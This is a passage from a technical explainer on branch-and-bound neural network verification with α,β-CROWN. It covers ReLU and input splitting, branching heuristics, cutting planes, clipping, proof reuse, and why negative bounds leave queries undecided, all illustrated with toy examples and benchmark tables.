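| Split, old intermediate bounds, β = 1 | δ − 0.5 | −0.35 |
| Split, new intermediate bounds, β = 0.2 | δ − 0.1 | 0.05 |

The last bound equals the true minimum of f. With δ = 0.15, the bound is above 0 on both halves, so the verifier discards both and returns UNSAT. This proves the property for every x from 0 to 1 using two subdomains.

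### Keeping the old intermediate bounds

In a large network, recomputing every intermediate bound after every split takes a lot of computation. Bunel and colleagues, who computed these bounds with LPs, noted that refreshing only some of the layers is sometimes enough, and that the benefit does not grow in proportion to the number of bounds refreshed. Wang and colleagues found a full update too slow for the networks they tested. They computed the intermediate bounds once for the whole region, and after each split updated only the bounds of the ReLU they had split. This makes the bounds looser, but the verifier can process many more subdomains in the same time, which was better for most of their networks.

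The example network can also be proved safe in this way, with a different sequence of splits. Let δ = 0.15 and keep the original upper lines for any ReLU that is not yet split. Splitting ReLU(x − 0.4) first gives a bound of −0.15 where it is active and −0.01 where it is inactive. Neither is enough, so the verifier splits both halves again, on ReLU(x − 0.6). This produces four subdomains:

- For x up to 0.4, where both ReLUs are inactive, the bound is 0.15.
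- For x from 0.4 to 0.6, where only ReLU(x − 0.4) is active, the bound is 0.05.
- For x from 0.6 to 1, where both are active, the bound is 0.15.
- The remaining combination needs x to be at most 0.4 and at least 0.6, so it contains no points.

The proof now takes seven bound computations, including the initial one, compared with three when the verifier refreshes the intermediate bounds. But each of the seven requires less computation, and in a network with thousands of hidden neurons this can easily make up for the extra splits.

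### Contradictory splits

Empty subdomains like the one above are common because the verifier adds split constraints without knowing whether any input satisfies them all. CROWN cannot detect an empty subdomain. It still relaxes the network over the whole box, and if the resulting bound is negative, the verifier keeps splitting the empty subdomain. Xu and colleagues therefore still needed an LP solver to check for contradictory splits.

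The multipliers expose the contradiction. For the constraints x − 0.4 ≤ 0 and x − 0.6 ≥ 0, β-CROWN adds one multiplier times (x − 0.4) and subtracts another times (x − 0.6). If both multipliers equal β, the two terms add up to

β(x − 0.4) − β(x − 0.6) = 0.2β,

whatever x is. The bound can therefore rise without limit as β grows. Even with δ = −1, where f is negative everywhere, the bound on this subdomain is −0.9 + 0.2β if α = 0.5, and it exceeds 0 once β is above 4.5. This is no error. A claim about every point of an empty set is true, and a subdomain with no points has no counterexamples.

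The verifier needs no special test for empty subdomains, since it discards any subdomain with a bound above 0. If the ascent stops too early, it may leave an empty subdomain on the list. Wang and colleagues point out that this takes extra time but does not affect soundness.

### Splitting the input instead

The verifier can also split the input box itself. In the example, halving the range of x at 0.5 gives the same two subdomains as splitting ReLU(x − 0.5). But each half is again a box, so CROWN can use the new limits directly, without a multiplier, and the improvement reaches every layer. Bunel and colleagues name this as an advantage over ReLU splits, which may not tighten the bounds of the layers before the split. For hidden ReLUs, the formula of Wang and colleagues includes only split constraints from earlier layers, so a split would not tighten the limits of other ReLUs in the same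 layer. The new limits in the two-subdomain proof above would have to come from an LP or an input split. Input splits also cannot create an empty subdomain.

Input splitting suits functions with few inputs, and Li and colleagues make it the standard method for control problems, where the inputs are often a few state variables such as positions and speeds. The simplest rule halves the longest side of the box. Li and colleagues usually prefer a rule that also uses the linear lower bound a·x + b, though they note that it does not always beat the simplest one. It halves the range of the input i with the largest |aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ), where lᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of that range. This product is how much the linear bound changes as input i crosses its range. If one side has length 2 and coefficient 0.1, and another has length 0.5 and coefficient 5, the products are 0.2 and 2.5, so the rule halves the shorter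 side.

Splitting inputs is impractical for images. Halving the range of each of 784 pixels once would produce 2^784 boxes, and halving the range of a single pixel usually changes the output very little. A ReLU split can divide the region according to a value the network computes from all the pixels. Bunel and colleagues add that large networks have many more unstable ReLUs than inputs, so a verifier that only splits inputs ignores most of the available splits.

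### Choosing which ReLU to split

The order of the splits can determine whether a proof takes a few subdomains or millions. Even in the example network, the best first split depends on how the verifier computes its bounds. The table gives the lower of the two bounds after one split, with the best α and β.

| ReLU split first | Old intermediate bounds | New intermediate bounds |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 0.5) | δ − 0.5 | δ − 0.1 |
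| ReLU(x − 0.4) or ReLU(x − 0.6) | δ − 0.3 | about δ − 0.17 |

ReLU(x − 0.5) is the best choice with new intermediate bounds and finishes the proof for δ = 0.15, but it is the worst choice with the old bounds.

Earlier verifiers used simpler methods to choose which ReLU to split. Reluplex split a ReLU after repairing its value too many times, and a solver called Planet had no rule for ranking ReLUs. Bunel and colleagues introduced BaBSR, a heuristic that estimates how much splitting each unstable ReLU would improve the lower bound and picks the one with the highest estimate. The estimates are rough but take little compute, because BaBSR does not compute a full bound for each candidate.

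Filtered smart branching (FSB) adds a second stage to BaBSR. It shortlists candidate splits by their BaBSR scores, tries each one, computes the resulting bounds by bound propagation, and keeps the split with the largest improvement. Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN with both heuristics on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 properties each and a one-hour time limit.

| Network | Average branches, BaBSR | Average branches, FSB | Average time, BaBSR | Average time, FSB |
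|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 509,609 | 208,018 | 226 s | 118 s |
| Wide | 217,691 | 116,913 | 118 s | 78 s |
| Deep | 205 | 41 | 6.1 s | 5.7 s |

FSB needed fewer branches on all three networks. On the deep network it needed a fifth as many, but the time hardly changed because that network's properties were easy and the search was already short.

FSB looks one split ahead. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether looking further ahead is worth the extra computation. In α,β-CROWN, they took the 15 ReLUs with the best BaBSR scores, simulated a split on each, and then simulated another split in each of the two halves. Doing this throughout the search would be too slow, so they did it only in the first five rounds and used FSB afterward. A poor early split adds the most work because every later subdomain inherits it.

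The score of a candidate is

S₀ + 0.5 · S⁺S⁻/(S⁺ + S⁻ + 1),

where S₀ rates the split itself and S⁺ and S⁻ rate the best follow-up in its active and inactive halves. The fraction favors balance. Follow-up scores of 9 and 1 give about 0.8, while 5 and 5 give about 2.3. A split that makes one half easy and leaves the other as hard as before achieves little, since the proof needs both.

Davis and colleagues compared the two strategies on six image networks. On UNSAT queries that needed branch and bound, lookahead's average speedup over FSB ranged from 15.4% to 24.3% across the networks, but the number of these queries solved rose only from 411 to 413. Using lookahead for one round or ten instead of five did not change the number solved. The paper's headline figure of up to 57% more solved queries comes from a different verifier, Marabou, which went from 30 to 47 on one benchmark.

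### When the search is guaranteed to finish

Wang and colleagues proved that β-CROWN with ReLU splitting is sound and complete. It is sound because each bound is valid on its subdomain and the subdomains cover the region. To see why it is complete, suppose the verifier has split all N unstable ReLUs, which leaves at most 2^N subdomains. On each subdomain, f is linear, every split constraint is a linear inequality in x, and no relaxation remains, so only the multipliers are left to optimize. The bound is a concave function of the multipliers, so the ascent can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't global, and the maximum equals the exact minimum of f on the subdomain. The lowest of these minimums is the minimum of f over the region, and its sign determines whether the property holds.

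The theorem depends on the ascent converging on the fully split subdomains, which a fixed number of steps does not ensure. Wang and colleagues propose a line search that chooses the length of each step to guarantee convergence. The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic and enough time and memory for up to 2^N subdomains. Wang and colleagues say that, in practice, the verifier usually finishes or times out before it has split every unstable ReLU.

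Input splitting has no finite list of cases. If the property holds by a positive margin, finitely many splits make the boxes small enough that the relaxation gap on each is less than the margin, and the proof succeeds. A smaller margin may require smaller boxes. If the minimum is exactly 0, the lower bound on a box that contains a minimizing point never rises above 0, and the verifier can settle the query only by evaluating f at such a point.

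The same limitation affects activations other than ReLU. A split makes a ReLU linear on each side, but a sigmoid, a sine or a square stays curved on any interval. A verifier can divide the input range of such a function and draw tighter lines on each part. For z² with z between −1 and 1, the best upper line is the constant 1, which is too high by 1 at z = 0. After a split at 0, the upper lines are −z on the left and z on the right, and neither is more than 0.25 too high. Halving the intervals again divides the largest error by four, but no number of splits removes it completely.

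In 2025, Shi, Jin and colleagues extended branch and bound to general nonlinear functions with a method called GenBaB. Davis and colleagues list GenBaB among the state-of-the-art complete verification tools. However, the 2^N argument does not apply to curved functions, so completeness for them can only mean that the verifier eventually proves any property that holds by a positive margin.

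## Why is the method efficient at proving that no counterexample exists?

Branch and bound may need up to 2^N subdomains for N unstable ReLUs, but most successful proofs need far fewer. With FSB, β-CROWN averaged 41 branches on the Deep network, fewer than the 64 on/off patterns of six ReLUs. The method is efficient because a proof of UNSAT only needs each bound to be tight enough to rule out counterexamples in its subdomain, and because a GPU can compute many bounds in parallel.

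### A proof needs only the sign

A lower bound above 0 proves the property even if it is far below the minimum of f, so the verifier does not need to find the best α and β. For the example network with δ = 0.6, every α between 0.4 and 0.6 gives a bound above 0. In the two-subdomain proof for δ = 0.15, the best β is 0.2, but any β between 0.1 and 0.3 proves both halves. Gradient ascent can therefore stop as soon as the bound is above 0.

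One such bound also covers every activation pattern in the subdomain. If 50 ReLUs are still unstable there, up to 2^50 patterns, or about 10^15, could occur. A positive bound rules out a counterexample in all of them, without the verifier having to compute which ones occur.

### Many subdomains at once

Subdomains are independent, so a GPU can bound many of them in one batch. Xu and colleagues used batches of 400 subdomains for the Base network and 200 for the Wide and Deep networks, and they estimate that a batch of n can speed up the search by a factor of up to n. Batching suits proofs particularly well because the verifier must process every subdomain on its list before it can return UNSAT, so bounding hundreds of them together wastes no work.

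In the results that Wang and colleagues collected for the Base network, a verifier that used the BaBSR heuristic and LP bounds averaged 1,021 branches in 2,368 seconds, or 2.3 seconds per branch. β-CROWN with the same heuristic averaged 509,609 branches in 226 seconds, or less than half a millisecond per branch. The baseline's time came from its developers, so some of this 5,000-fold difference may be due to hardware.

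### How the work grows as the margin shrinks

A verifier can discard a subdomain when the relaxation gap there is smaller than the minimum of f in that subdomain. This minimum is never below the margin, so a gap smaller than the margin is always enough. The amount of splitting therefore depends on the size of the gap relative to the margin.

The example network shows this on a small scale. Suppose the verifier keeps the old intermediate bounds, uses the best α and β, and splits ReLU(x − 0.4) first and ReLU(x − 0.6) next. The number of bounds it has to compute then depends on the margin, δ − 0.1:

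| Margin | Bounds computed |
|---|---|
| Above 0.4 | 1 |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.4 | 3 |
| Above 0.06, up to 0.2 | 5 |
| Above 0, up to 0.06 | 7 |

Three ReLUs are too few to show exponential growth, so consider a network with 20 inputs, each between 0 and 1 and each with its own copy of the three ReLUs:

f(x₁, …, x₂₀) = Δ + d(x₁) + … + d(x₂₀), where d(x) = −ReLU(x − 0.4) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.6).

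The minimum of d is −0.1, so the margin is Δ − 2. CROWN's best lower bound for each d is −0.5, which rises to −0.1 once the verifier splits the range of d's input in half at 0.5. Each unsplit input therefore adds 0.4 to the gap. After the verifier has split s inputs, there are 2^s subdomains, each with a gap of 0.4 × (20 − s).

With a margin of 8.1, the first bound is already above 0. With a margin of 4.1, the verifier has to split 10 inputs, which gives 1,024 subdomains. With a margin of 0.1, it has to split all 20, which gives 1,048,576. Each reduction of 0.4 in the margin doubles the number of subdomains.

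The inputs in this problem do not interact, so a method that handled each one separately would need only 40 subdomains. Plain branch and bound instead proves the same fact about x₁ again for every combination of the other 19 inputs. Much of the later work on α,β-CROWN is meant to avoid this repetition.

### What the early papers measured

Xu et al. and Wang et al. tested their methods on the same family of CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of one hour per query. The table shows the average times that Wang et al. report, with the percentage of queries that timed out in parentheses.

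| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet, a mixed integer solver | 2,850 s (68%) | 2,418 s (46%) | 2,302 s (40%) |
| LP bounds, BaBSR splits | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) |
| α-CROWN, BaBSR splits | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
| BaDNB, another GPU method | 309 s (7%) | 166 s (4%) | 10.5 s (0%) |
| β-CROWN, FSB splits | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |

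Xu and colleagues also sorted the queries for the Base network by difficulty. On the easy ones, α-CROWN needed more than four times as many branches as the LP verifier (2,589 against 585) but was 44 times as fast. On the hard ones, α-CROWN was only about 4.5 times as fast and timed out on 13% of the queries. This understates the speedup on hard queries, because the LP verifier reached the one-hour limit on 35% of them.

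Wang and colleagues then tested whether many fast, loose bounds could beat a single tight one. They compared β-CROWN with SDP-FO, which uses semidefinite programming, a convex relaxation that can be tighter than a linear one but takes much more computation. They also included PRIMA, which relaxes several ReLUs jointly. They measured verified accuracy, the percentage of test images for which the verifier proves that the network's correct answer cannot change. The last column shows the percentage of images on which a PGD attack found no counterexample, which is an upper limit on verified accuracy.

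| Network | CROWN | SDP-FO | PRIMA | β-CROWN | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 1.0 | 43.4 | 44.5 | 70.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5 | 32.8 | 38.0 | 46.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv-4 | 41.5 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

On these three networks, β-CROWN took between 6 and 32 seconds per image on average. SDP-FO takes two to three hours for a single property, so Wang and colleagues took its accuracy figures from the SDP-FO paper. They also compared the two methods' lower bounds directly on two networks, using 100 random test images. β-CROWN's bound was tighter for every image and took 3 minutes on average, compared with 178 for SDP-FO. Each of β-CROWN's subdomains is still subject to the convex relaxation barrier, but splitting tightened the overall bound enough to compensate.

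These results date from 2020 and 2021 and don't cover everything in the current tool. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes a description of the tool by the α,β-CROWN team. In that description, β-CROWN is still the central method, but the tool also has two cutting-plane methods, branching for general nonlinear functions, and a mixed integer formulation for smaller networks.

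### Cutting planes

Zhang, Wang and colleagues began their work on cutting planes after finding queries on which the best neural network verifiers timed out but a general-purpose mixed integer programming (MIP) solver finished fairly quickly, sometimes without any branching (*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, 2022). A MIP formulation gives each unstable ReLU an extra variable, which is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive. If the variable may take any value from 0 to 1, the formulation reduces to the triangle relaxation. MIP solvers tighten this relaxation with cutting planes, or cuts. A cut is a linear inequality that every valid solution satisfies but that excludes some of the impossible combinations the relaxation allows.

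Two cuts are enough for the example network. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, and its output never rises faster than its input. It follows that, for every x,

ReLU(x − 0.6) ≤ ReLU(x − 0.5) and ReLU(x − 0.4) ≤ ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1.

Adding the two inequalities gives ReLU(x − 0.4) + ReLU(x − 0.6) ≤ 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1, and therefore f(x) ≥ δ − 0.1. This bound is the exact minimum of f, and the verifier reaches it without splitting. In the network with 20 inputs, 40 such cuts would replace a million subdomains.

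GCP-CROWN, introduced by Zhang and colleagues, adds cuts to bound propagation the way β-CROWN adds split constraints, with a multiplier for each cut. A cut can combine the inputs, outputs and on/off variables of ReLUs in any layers, which earlier versions of CROWN could not handle.

Zhang and colleagues obtained the cuts by running a MIP solver on the CPU, with the solver's branching switched off, while branch and bound ran on the GPU. The combination solved every query in the oval20 benchmark in under five seconds on average. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many queries as the winner of the 2021 competition, an earlier version of α,β-CROWN.

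### Cuts from subdomains already solved

The MIP solver becomes a bottleneck for large networks, where it may not return any cuts before the time limit. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) introduces BICCOS, a method that gets cuts from the branch-and-bound search instead.

Suppose the verifier has proved a subdomain safe in which ReLUs 1 and 3 are both inactive. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them active. If z₁ and z₃ are their on/off variables, this gives the cut

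z₁ + z₃ ≥ 1.

The cut may exclude actual inputs, but only those on which the verifier has already proved that f is above 0. A bound computed with the cut can therefore be higher than the true minimum of f, but the proof remains valid.

In this raw form the cut is useless for the rest of the same search tree. Any other subdomain in the tree differs from the solved one in at least one split, so it already satisfies the cut. BICCOS gets around this in two ways:

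- It tries to shorten the cut. It scores how much each split contributed to the proof, drops splits that seem to matter little, and checks whether the bound stays above 0. If ReLU 3 being inactive is enough by itself, the cut becomes z₃ ≥ 1, which excludes twice as many patterns and can help in subdomains where the verifier has not yet split ReLU 3.
- Before the main search, it grows several shallow trees that split on different ReLUs. Cuts from one tree can then tighten bounds in another.

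All subdomains share one set of cuts, so a cut may contain variables that a subdomain's splits have already fixed. Zhou and colleagues also had to extend GCP-CROWN to handle such cuts. They report that BICCOS can generate hundreds of useful cuts during a search. It also works on the large networks in the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, which the MIP-based version could not handle.

### Clipping away the safe part of a subdomain

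A bound that fails to verify a whole subdomain can still prove that part of it is safe. Clip-and-Verify, which the α,β-CROWN team added in 2025, removes the parts proved safe and tightens the intermediate bounds on the rest. It works with both input splits and ReLU splits.

The example network shows how clipping can help. With δ = 0.15, CROWN's bound for α = 0 is 0.15 − x. Its minimum is negative, but the bound is above 0 wherever x is below 0.15. For α = 1 the bound is x − 0.85, which is above 0 wherever x is above 0.85, so a counterexample could only lie between 0.15 and 0.85. Recomputing the intermediate bounds for this smaller interval and clipping again leaves 0.3 to 0.7, and a third round leaves 0.45 to 0.55. On this last interval, ReLU(x − 0.4) is always active and ReLU(x − 0.6) is always inactive, and with α = 0.5 the lower bound is 0.05, which completes the proof without a split.

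In their description in Kaulen and colleagues, the developers say that Clip-and-Verify can reduce both the problem size and the total running time by more than 50% when verifying neural Lyapunov functions, which certify that a controlled system is stable. They chose this kind of problem themselves.

### Bounding a few ReLUs together

The two cuts for the example network each link a pair of ReLUs. Such inequalities are called multi-neuron relaxations, and a large network has far too many pairs to treat them all. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, generate them for only two or three neurons at a time. They choose these neurons with a modified branching heuristic, reasoning that a neuron worth splitting probably also has too loose a relaxation.

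The method computes bounds on sums and differences of the chosen neurons' outputs. For two ReLUs, it computes a bound for each of the four combinations of active and inactive, then keeps the weakest, which is valid in all four cases. The number of inequalities grows exponentially with the number of neurons chosen, from 4 for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four, so Shmuel and Katz stop at three.

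Shmuel and Katz tested the method in Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and used it only before the first split because repeating it throughout the search would take too long. Marabou solved 301 of 344 queries with the method, up from 202 without it. The average time per solved query fell from 751 to 619 seconds, even though the solved queries now included many that had previously timed out. A version that applied the method to nearly all neurons solved only 94. The extra computation also made many easy queries slower. They did not test the method in α,β-CROWN, which already has other ways to obtain cuts, so the gain there could be much smaller.

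### Reusing proofs between queries

Users often run a series of similar queries on one network. For example, to find the largest tolerance ε at which an image is safe, a program repeatedly raises or lowers ε and checks again. Verifiers normally start each query from scratch.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores every combination of ReLU states the verifier has proved free of counterexamples, called a conflict. In a later query, a SAT solver, which is a program that solves true-or-false logic problems, compares the current splits with the stored conflicts. If the splits contain a whole conflict, the verifier discards the subdomain. If they contain all but one of its states, the remaining ReLU must be in the opposite state to the one in the conflict, and the verifier can fix it without a split.

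Reusing a conflict is sound only if the later query is at least as restrictive as the earlier one. A conflict proved for ε = 0.04 also holds for ε = 0.02, because the smaller box lies inside the larger one, but it may not hold for ε = 0.06. The conflict contains the same information as a BICCOS cut before shortening, but it is useful here because the new query has a new search tree.

Elsaleh and colleagues also worked in Marabou. In a search for the largest safe tolerance of MNIST images, reuse cut the average time from 316 to 234 seconds and raised the number of images finished from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. On 491 queries about a spacecraft docking controller, where the program repeatedly divided the input region, the average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds. The method does not help with a single query that the verifier runs only once.

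### Where the efficiency ends

All these methods reduce the number of subdomains, but none removes the exponential worst case. Efficiency depends on having few unstable ReLUs and a gap not much larger than the margin. A larger perturbation makes both conditions harder to meet.

In the example network, let x range from 0.5 − r to 0.5 + r. Up to r = 0.1, only ReLU(x − 0.5) is unstable, and CROWN with the best α finds the exact minimum. Beyond r = 0.1, all three ReLUs are unstable, and the gap is r − 0.1. With δ = 0.15, a single pass therefore proves the property only for r below 0.15, although the property holds for every r. In a deep network, the effect is usually worse because wider limits in one layer widen the limits in the next.

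How a network was trained matters at least as much. The networks in the comparison with SDP-FO were trained adversarially, which can make a network robust without making it easy to verify. On CNN-B-Adv, β-CROWN verified 46.5% of the images, while PGD attacks put an upper limit of 65% on the share that could be verified. The 18.5% in between were neither proven robust nor successfully attacked. On a small convolutional MNIST network from another set, this gap was only half a percentage point. Networks trained to have tight relaxed bounds are also much easier to verify, as Salman and colleagues found for single-pass methods.

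Model size was also a limit. In 2021, Wang and colleagues wrote that all verifiers based on branch and bound, including theirs, could handle only relatively small models, far from the scale of ImageNet, a standard collection of large photographs. BICCOS has since handled larger models, but the TinyImageNet dataset used to test it is still a reduced version of ImageNet.

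## Why does a negative lower bound not show that a counterexample exists?

A lower bound above 0 proves the property, but if the bound is negative, the minimum of f can still be positive or negative, as Wang and colleagues note. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) call such a query undecided in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*.

The example network shows how similar the two cases can look:

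f(x) = δ − ReLU(x − 0.4) + 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.6), with x from 0 to 1.

The best lower bound α-CROWN can give for the whole interval is δ − 0.5. This is −0.35 at δ = 0.15, where the property holds, and −0.41 at δ = 0.09, where it fails. The bound is negative for every δ below 0.5, but a counterexample exists only if δ is at most 0.1.

A relaxation encloses all outputs the network can produce on the region in a larger convex set. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) explains that if this larger set contains no violation, the true set contains none either. A violation in the larger set does not show that the network has one, because the larger set also includes outputs that no input produces. In the example with δ = 0.09, the relaxation allows an output of −0.41 at x = 0.5, where f is actually −0.01.

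A verifier can return UNSAT once its lower bound on the minimum of f is above 0, but to return SAT it needs an upper bound that is 0 or less. Bunel and colleagues point out that the value of f at any point in the region is an upper bound, since the minimum cannot be higher. For δ = 0.09, the lower bound is −0.41 and f is 0.09 at x = 0, so the minimum is between −0.41 and 0.09, and the verifier cannot yet return either answer.

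One explanation for α,β-CROWN's supposed weakness on SAT queries is that its bounds rarely reach the satisfiable threshold. Taken literally, this is misleading, because a lower bound has no such threshold. A bound of −41 would not prove SAT any more than −0.41 does. Splitting also moves the bound the other way: it rises toward the true minimum, and on a SAT query it can never get above 0. But the explanation does make sense for the three ways in which bounding can lead to a counterexample:

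- The verifier finds an upper bound on f of 0 or less over a whole subdomain.
- It fixes the state of every ReLU in a subdomain and computes the exact minimum there.
- It tests the real network at the point where the linear lower bound is lowest.

### Bounding f from above

CROWN can compute an upper bound on f the same way it computes the upper bound on a hidden ReLU's input, and Li and colleagues derive the lower and upper bounds together. If the upper bound over a subdomain is 0 or less, every point in that subdomain is a counterexample, so the verifier can return any of them.

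A negative upper bound on f proves SAT, but it requires every point in the region to violate the property, whereas SAT requires only one. In a robustness query, the region surrounds an image that the network normally classifies correctly, so f is positive at the center and the upper bound for the whole region must be positive too. To prove SAT this way, the verifier first has to isolate a subdomain where every point violates the property.

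With δ = 0.09, the best upper bound for the whole interval is 0.49, and the counterexamples lie between 0.49 and 0.51. The verifier must halve the interval seven times to get a piece that lies entirely between those two values, such as the one from 0.4922 to 0.5.

More inputs make this much harder. Take the network from the previous section with 20 inputs, each with its own copy of the dip, and set its constant Δ to 1.99 so that the minimum is again −0.01. Near the minimum,

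f(x) = −0.01 + |x₁ − 0.5| + … + |x₂₀ − 0.5|,

so the counterexamples are the points whose 20 distances from 0.5 add up to at most 0.01. A box produced by halving fits inside this set only if its 20 side lengths also add up to at most 0.01. That takes 11 halvings of every input, or 220 in a row, to establish something that one evaluation at the right point would have shown.

### Fixing every ReLU

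On a subdomain with no unstable ReLUs left, f is linear, so a linear program (LP) gives the exact minimum and a point where f reaches it. For x from 0.4 to 0.5, the example network is f(x) = 0.49 − x, and the LP returns x = 0.5, where f(x) = −0.01.

β-CROWN can compute this minimum without an LP solver, but it does not necessarily find the point. Suppose the subdomain comes from ReLU splits, so that β-CROWN minimizes over the original interval from 0 to 1. The constraint x − 0.5 < 0 adds β(x − 0.5) to the function, and the best multiplier is β = 1:

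0.49 − x + (x − 0.5) = −0.01 for every x.

The value is exact, but the function is flat, so it doesn't indicate where the counterexample is. The verifier would also have to confirm that the ascent had converged, because an unfinished ascent can give a negative bound on a subdomain where f is positive everywhere.

The main difficulty is how deep the search must go. Planet, an early solver that Bunel and colleagues compare with others, returned SAT only after it had assigned a state to every ReLU. Current verifiers rarely search that far. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) studied 690 queries on networks with 512 to 6,756 ReLUs. More than half of their baseline verifier's search trees had between 50 and 1,000 nodes. A tree with 1,000 nodes has fewer than 500 splits, which is too few to split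 every ReLU in even the smallest network, even if all the splits lay on one path. If the tree is balanced, each path has only about nine splits.

The comparison is rough, because many ReLUs are stable from the start and others become stable as the subdomain shrinks. In the example, two splits are enough to make f linear for x between 0.4 and 0.5, since ReLU(x − 0.6) is inactive whenever ReLU(x − 0.5) is. But a verifier will usually run out of time on a network with thousands of unstable ReLUs long before it reaches a subdomain with none.

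### Testing the point where the bound is lowest

CROWN minimizes its linear bound over a box by setting each input to one end of its range, which gives a candidate point. The verifier can run the real network on this point with very little compute. If f is 0 or less there, the point is a counterexample. Otherwise, the candidate is spurious and the query remains open.

Zhang and colleagues treat this test as a standard part of branch and bound and illustrate it with a small network that has two inputs. The bound for the whole region is −2.1, and the candidate is spurious. After one split, the bounds are −2 and −1.8, and both candidates are spurious. The next splits produce four subdomains. Two have a bound of 0.4, so the verifier discards them. The other two have bounds of −0.3 and −1.4, and only the candidate from the subdomain with the bound of −1.4 is a real counterexample. Four of the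 five candidates were spurious, even though the whole region contained a counterexample.

To see when a candidate is real, let g be the linear bound, x̂ the point where it is lowest, and L = g(x̂) the resulting lower bound. Then

f(x̂) = L + (f(x̂) − g(x̂)).

The term in parentheses is the relaxation error at x̂. It is nonnegative if x̂ lies in the subdomain, and the candidate is a counterexample only if the error is at most |L|. Minimizing g leads to points where g is low, and g may be low at a point simply because the error there is large.

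The table covers the example network with δ = 0.09. For the last two rows, the verifier has halved the interval and recomputed the intermediate bounds, which gives the linear bounds 0.09 − 0.2x and −0.11 + 0.2x.

| Region and slope | Lower bound | Candidate | f at the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1, α = 0 | −0.91 | x = 1 | 0.09 |
| 0 to 1, α = 1 | −0.91 | x = 0 | 0.09 |
| 0 to 1, α = 0.5 | −0.41 | none, the bound is flat | – |
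| 0 to 0.5 | −0.01 | x = 0.5 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.01 | x = 0.5 | −0.01 |

Before the split, the poor slopes give the wrong candidate points and the best slope gives none. After the split, both halves give x = 0.5, and a single evaluation there shows that the query is SAT.

The verifier succeeds partly by luck, because the midpoint of the interval happens to be a counterexample. If an input's coefficient is not zero, the candidate takes an end value for that input, so it can miss a counterexample inside a box until a split places a boundary near it. If the region had been 0 to 0.9, the verifier would have split it at 0.45, and the best bound for the upper half would have been about −0.04 and flat again.

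Optimizing α can flatten the bounds. Large coefficients lower the minimum over a box, so gradient ascent can often raise the bound by shrinking them toward zero. When an input's coefficient is zero, the linear bound is the same for every value of that input, so minimizing it doesn't indicate which value to try. In this example, α-CROWN and a linear program both give a bound of −0.41 over the whole interval, but only the linear program's solution identifies a specific point, x = 0.5. An LP-based verifier would therefore find the counterexample before making any split.

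Reluplex used another kind of candidate, an assignment of values to all neurons that satisfies the linear constraints but may violate some ReLUs. Bunel and colleagues trace Reluplex on a network whose output is −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −2 and 2. The property requires the output to stay above −5. Reluplex begins with both inputs at 0 and sets the two ReLU outputs to 1 and 4, which gives an output of −5 and an apparent violation. The real output for those inputs is 0. After one repair, Reluplex moves both inputs to −2, where the real output is −4. This candidate is also spurious, and no repair could produce a real counterexample, because the network's lowest output is −4.

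De Palma and colleagues compute bounds with β-CROWN and evaluate the network at the candidate point of every subproblem. They also start a gradient-based attack from some of these points, so a candidate that is not a counterexample can still lead to one nearby.

### A low bound can come from a loose relaxation

The bound is the value of f at the candidate minus the relaxation error there, so a low bound may reflect either a low value of f or a large error. Counterexamples are therefore not necessarily most likely where the bound is lowest.

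A small change to the example network shows the problem. Keep δ = 0.09 and add two more ReLUs that cancel each other exactly:

5·ReLU(x − 0.8) − 5·ReLU(x − 0.8).

The function f is the same as before, but CROWN relaxes the two ReLUs separately, so the relaxed terms no longer cancel. If the verifier divides the interval into quarters and recomputes the intermediate bounds, it gets the following results.

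| Subdomain | True minimum | Best lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.09 | −0.11 |

The quarter with the lowest bound contains no counterexample, since f is 0.09 at every point in it. A verifier that always split the subdomain with the lowest bound would work on this quarter first and would need two more splits to discard it. The delay does not matter here, because the candidate test at x = 0.5 has already found a counterexample. It could matter a lot in a larger network, where candidates may keep failing for many more splits. Trained networks are unlikely to contain exact duplicates, but large positive and negative terms that nearly cancel would have the same effect.

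Zhang and colleagues use a low bound as evidence that a subdomain may contain a counterexample. They score each subdomain by combining its bound with the number of splits already made, since a bound that is still negative after many splits is less likely to be due to relaxation error. They warn that a greedy search based on this score can get stuck in the wrong part of the tree.

### The list that never becomes empty

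Suppose a subdomain contains a counterexample x*. The subdomain's lower bound is at most the minimum of f on the subdomain, which is at most f(x*), which is at most 0. The verifier can therefore never discard this subdomain. If it splits the subdomain, x* falls into one of the parts, and the same argument applies to that part.

This makes the method sound, but it also means that the list never becomes empty on a SAT query. The branch-and-bound algorithm that Li and colleagues print can only exit by returning "Verified" when the list is empty. Their full pipeline uses a separate falsifier to look for counterexamples. Without it or some other test of individual points, the algorithm would run on a SAT query until it reached its time limit.

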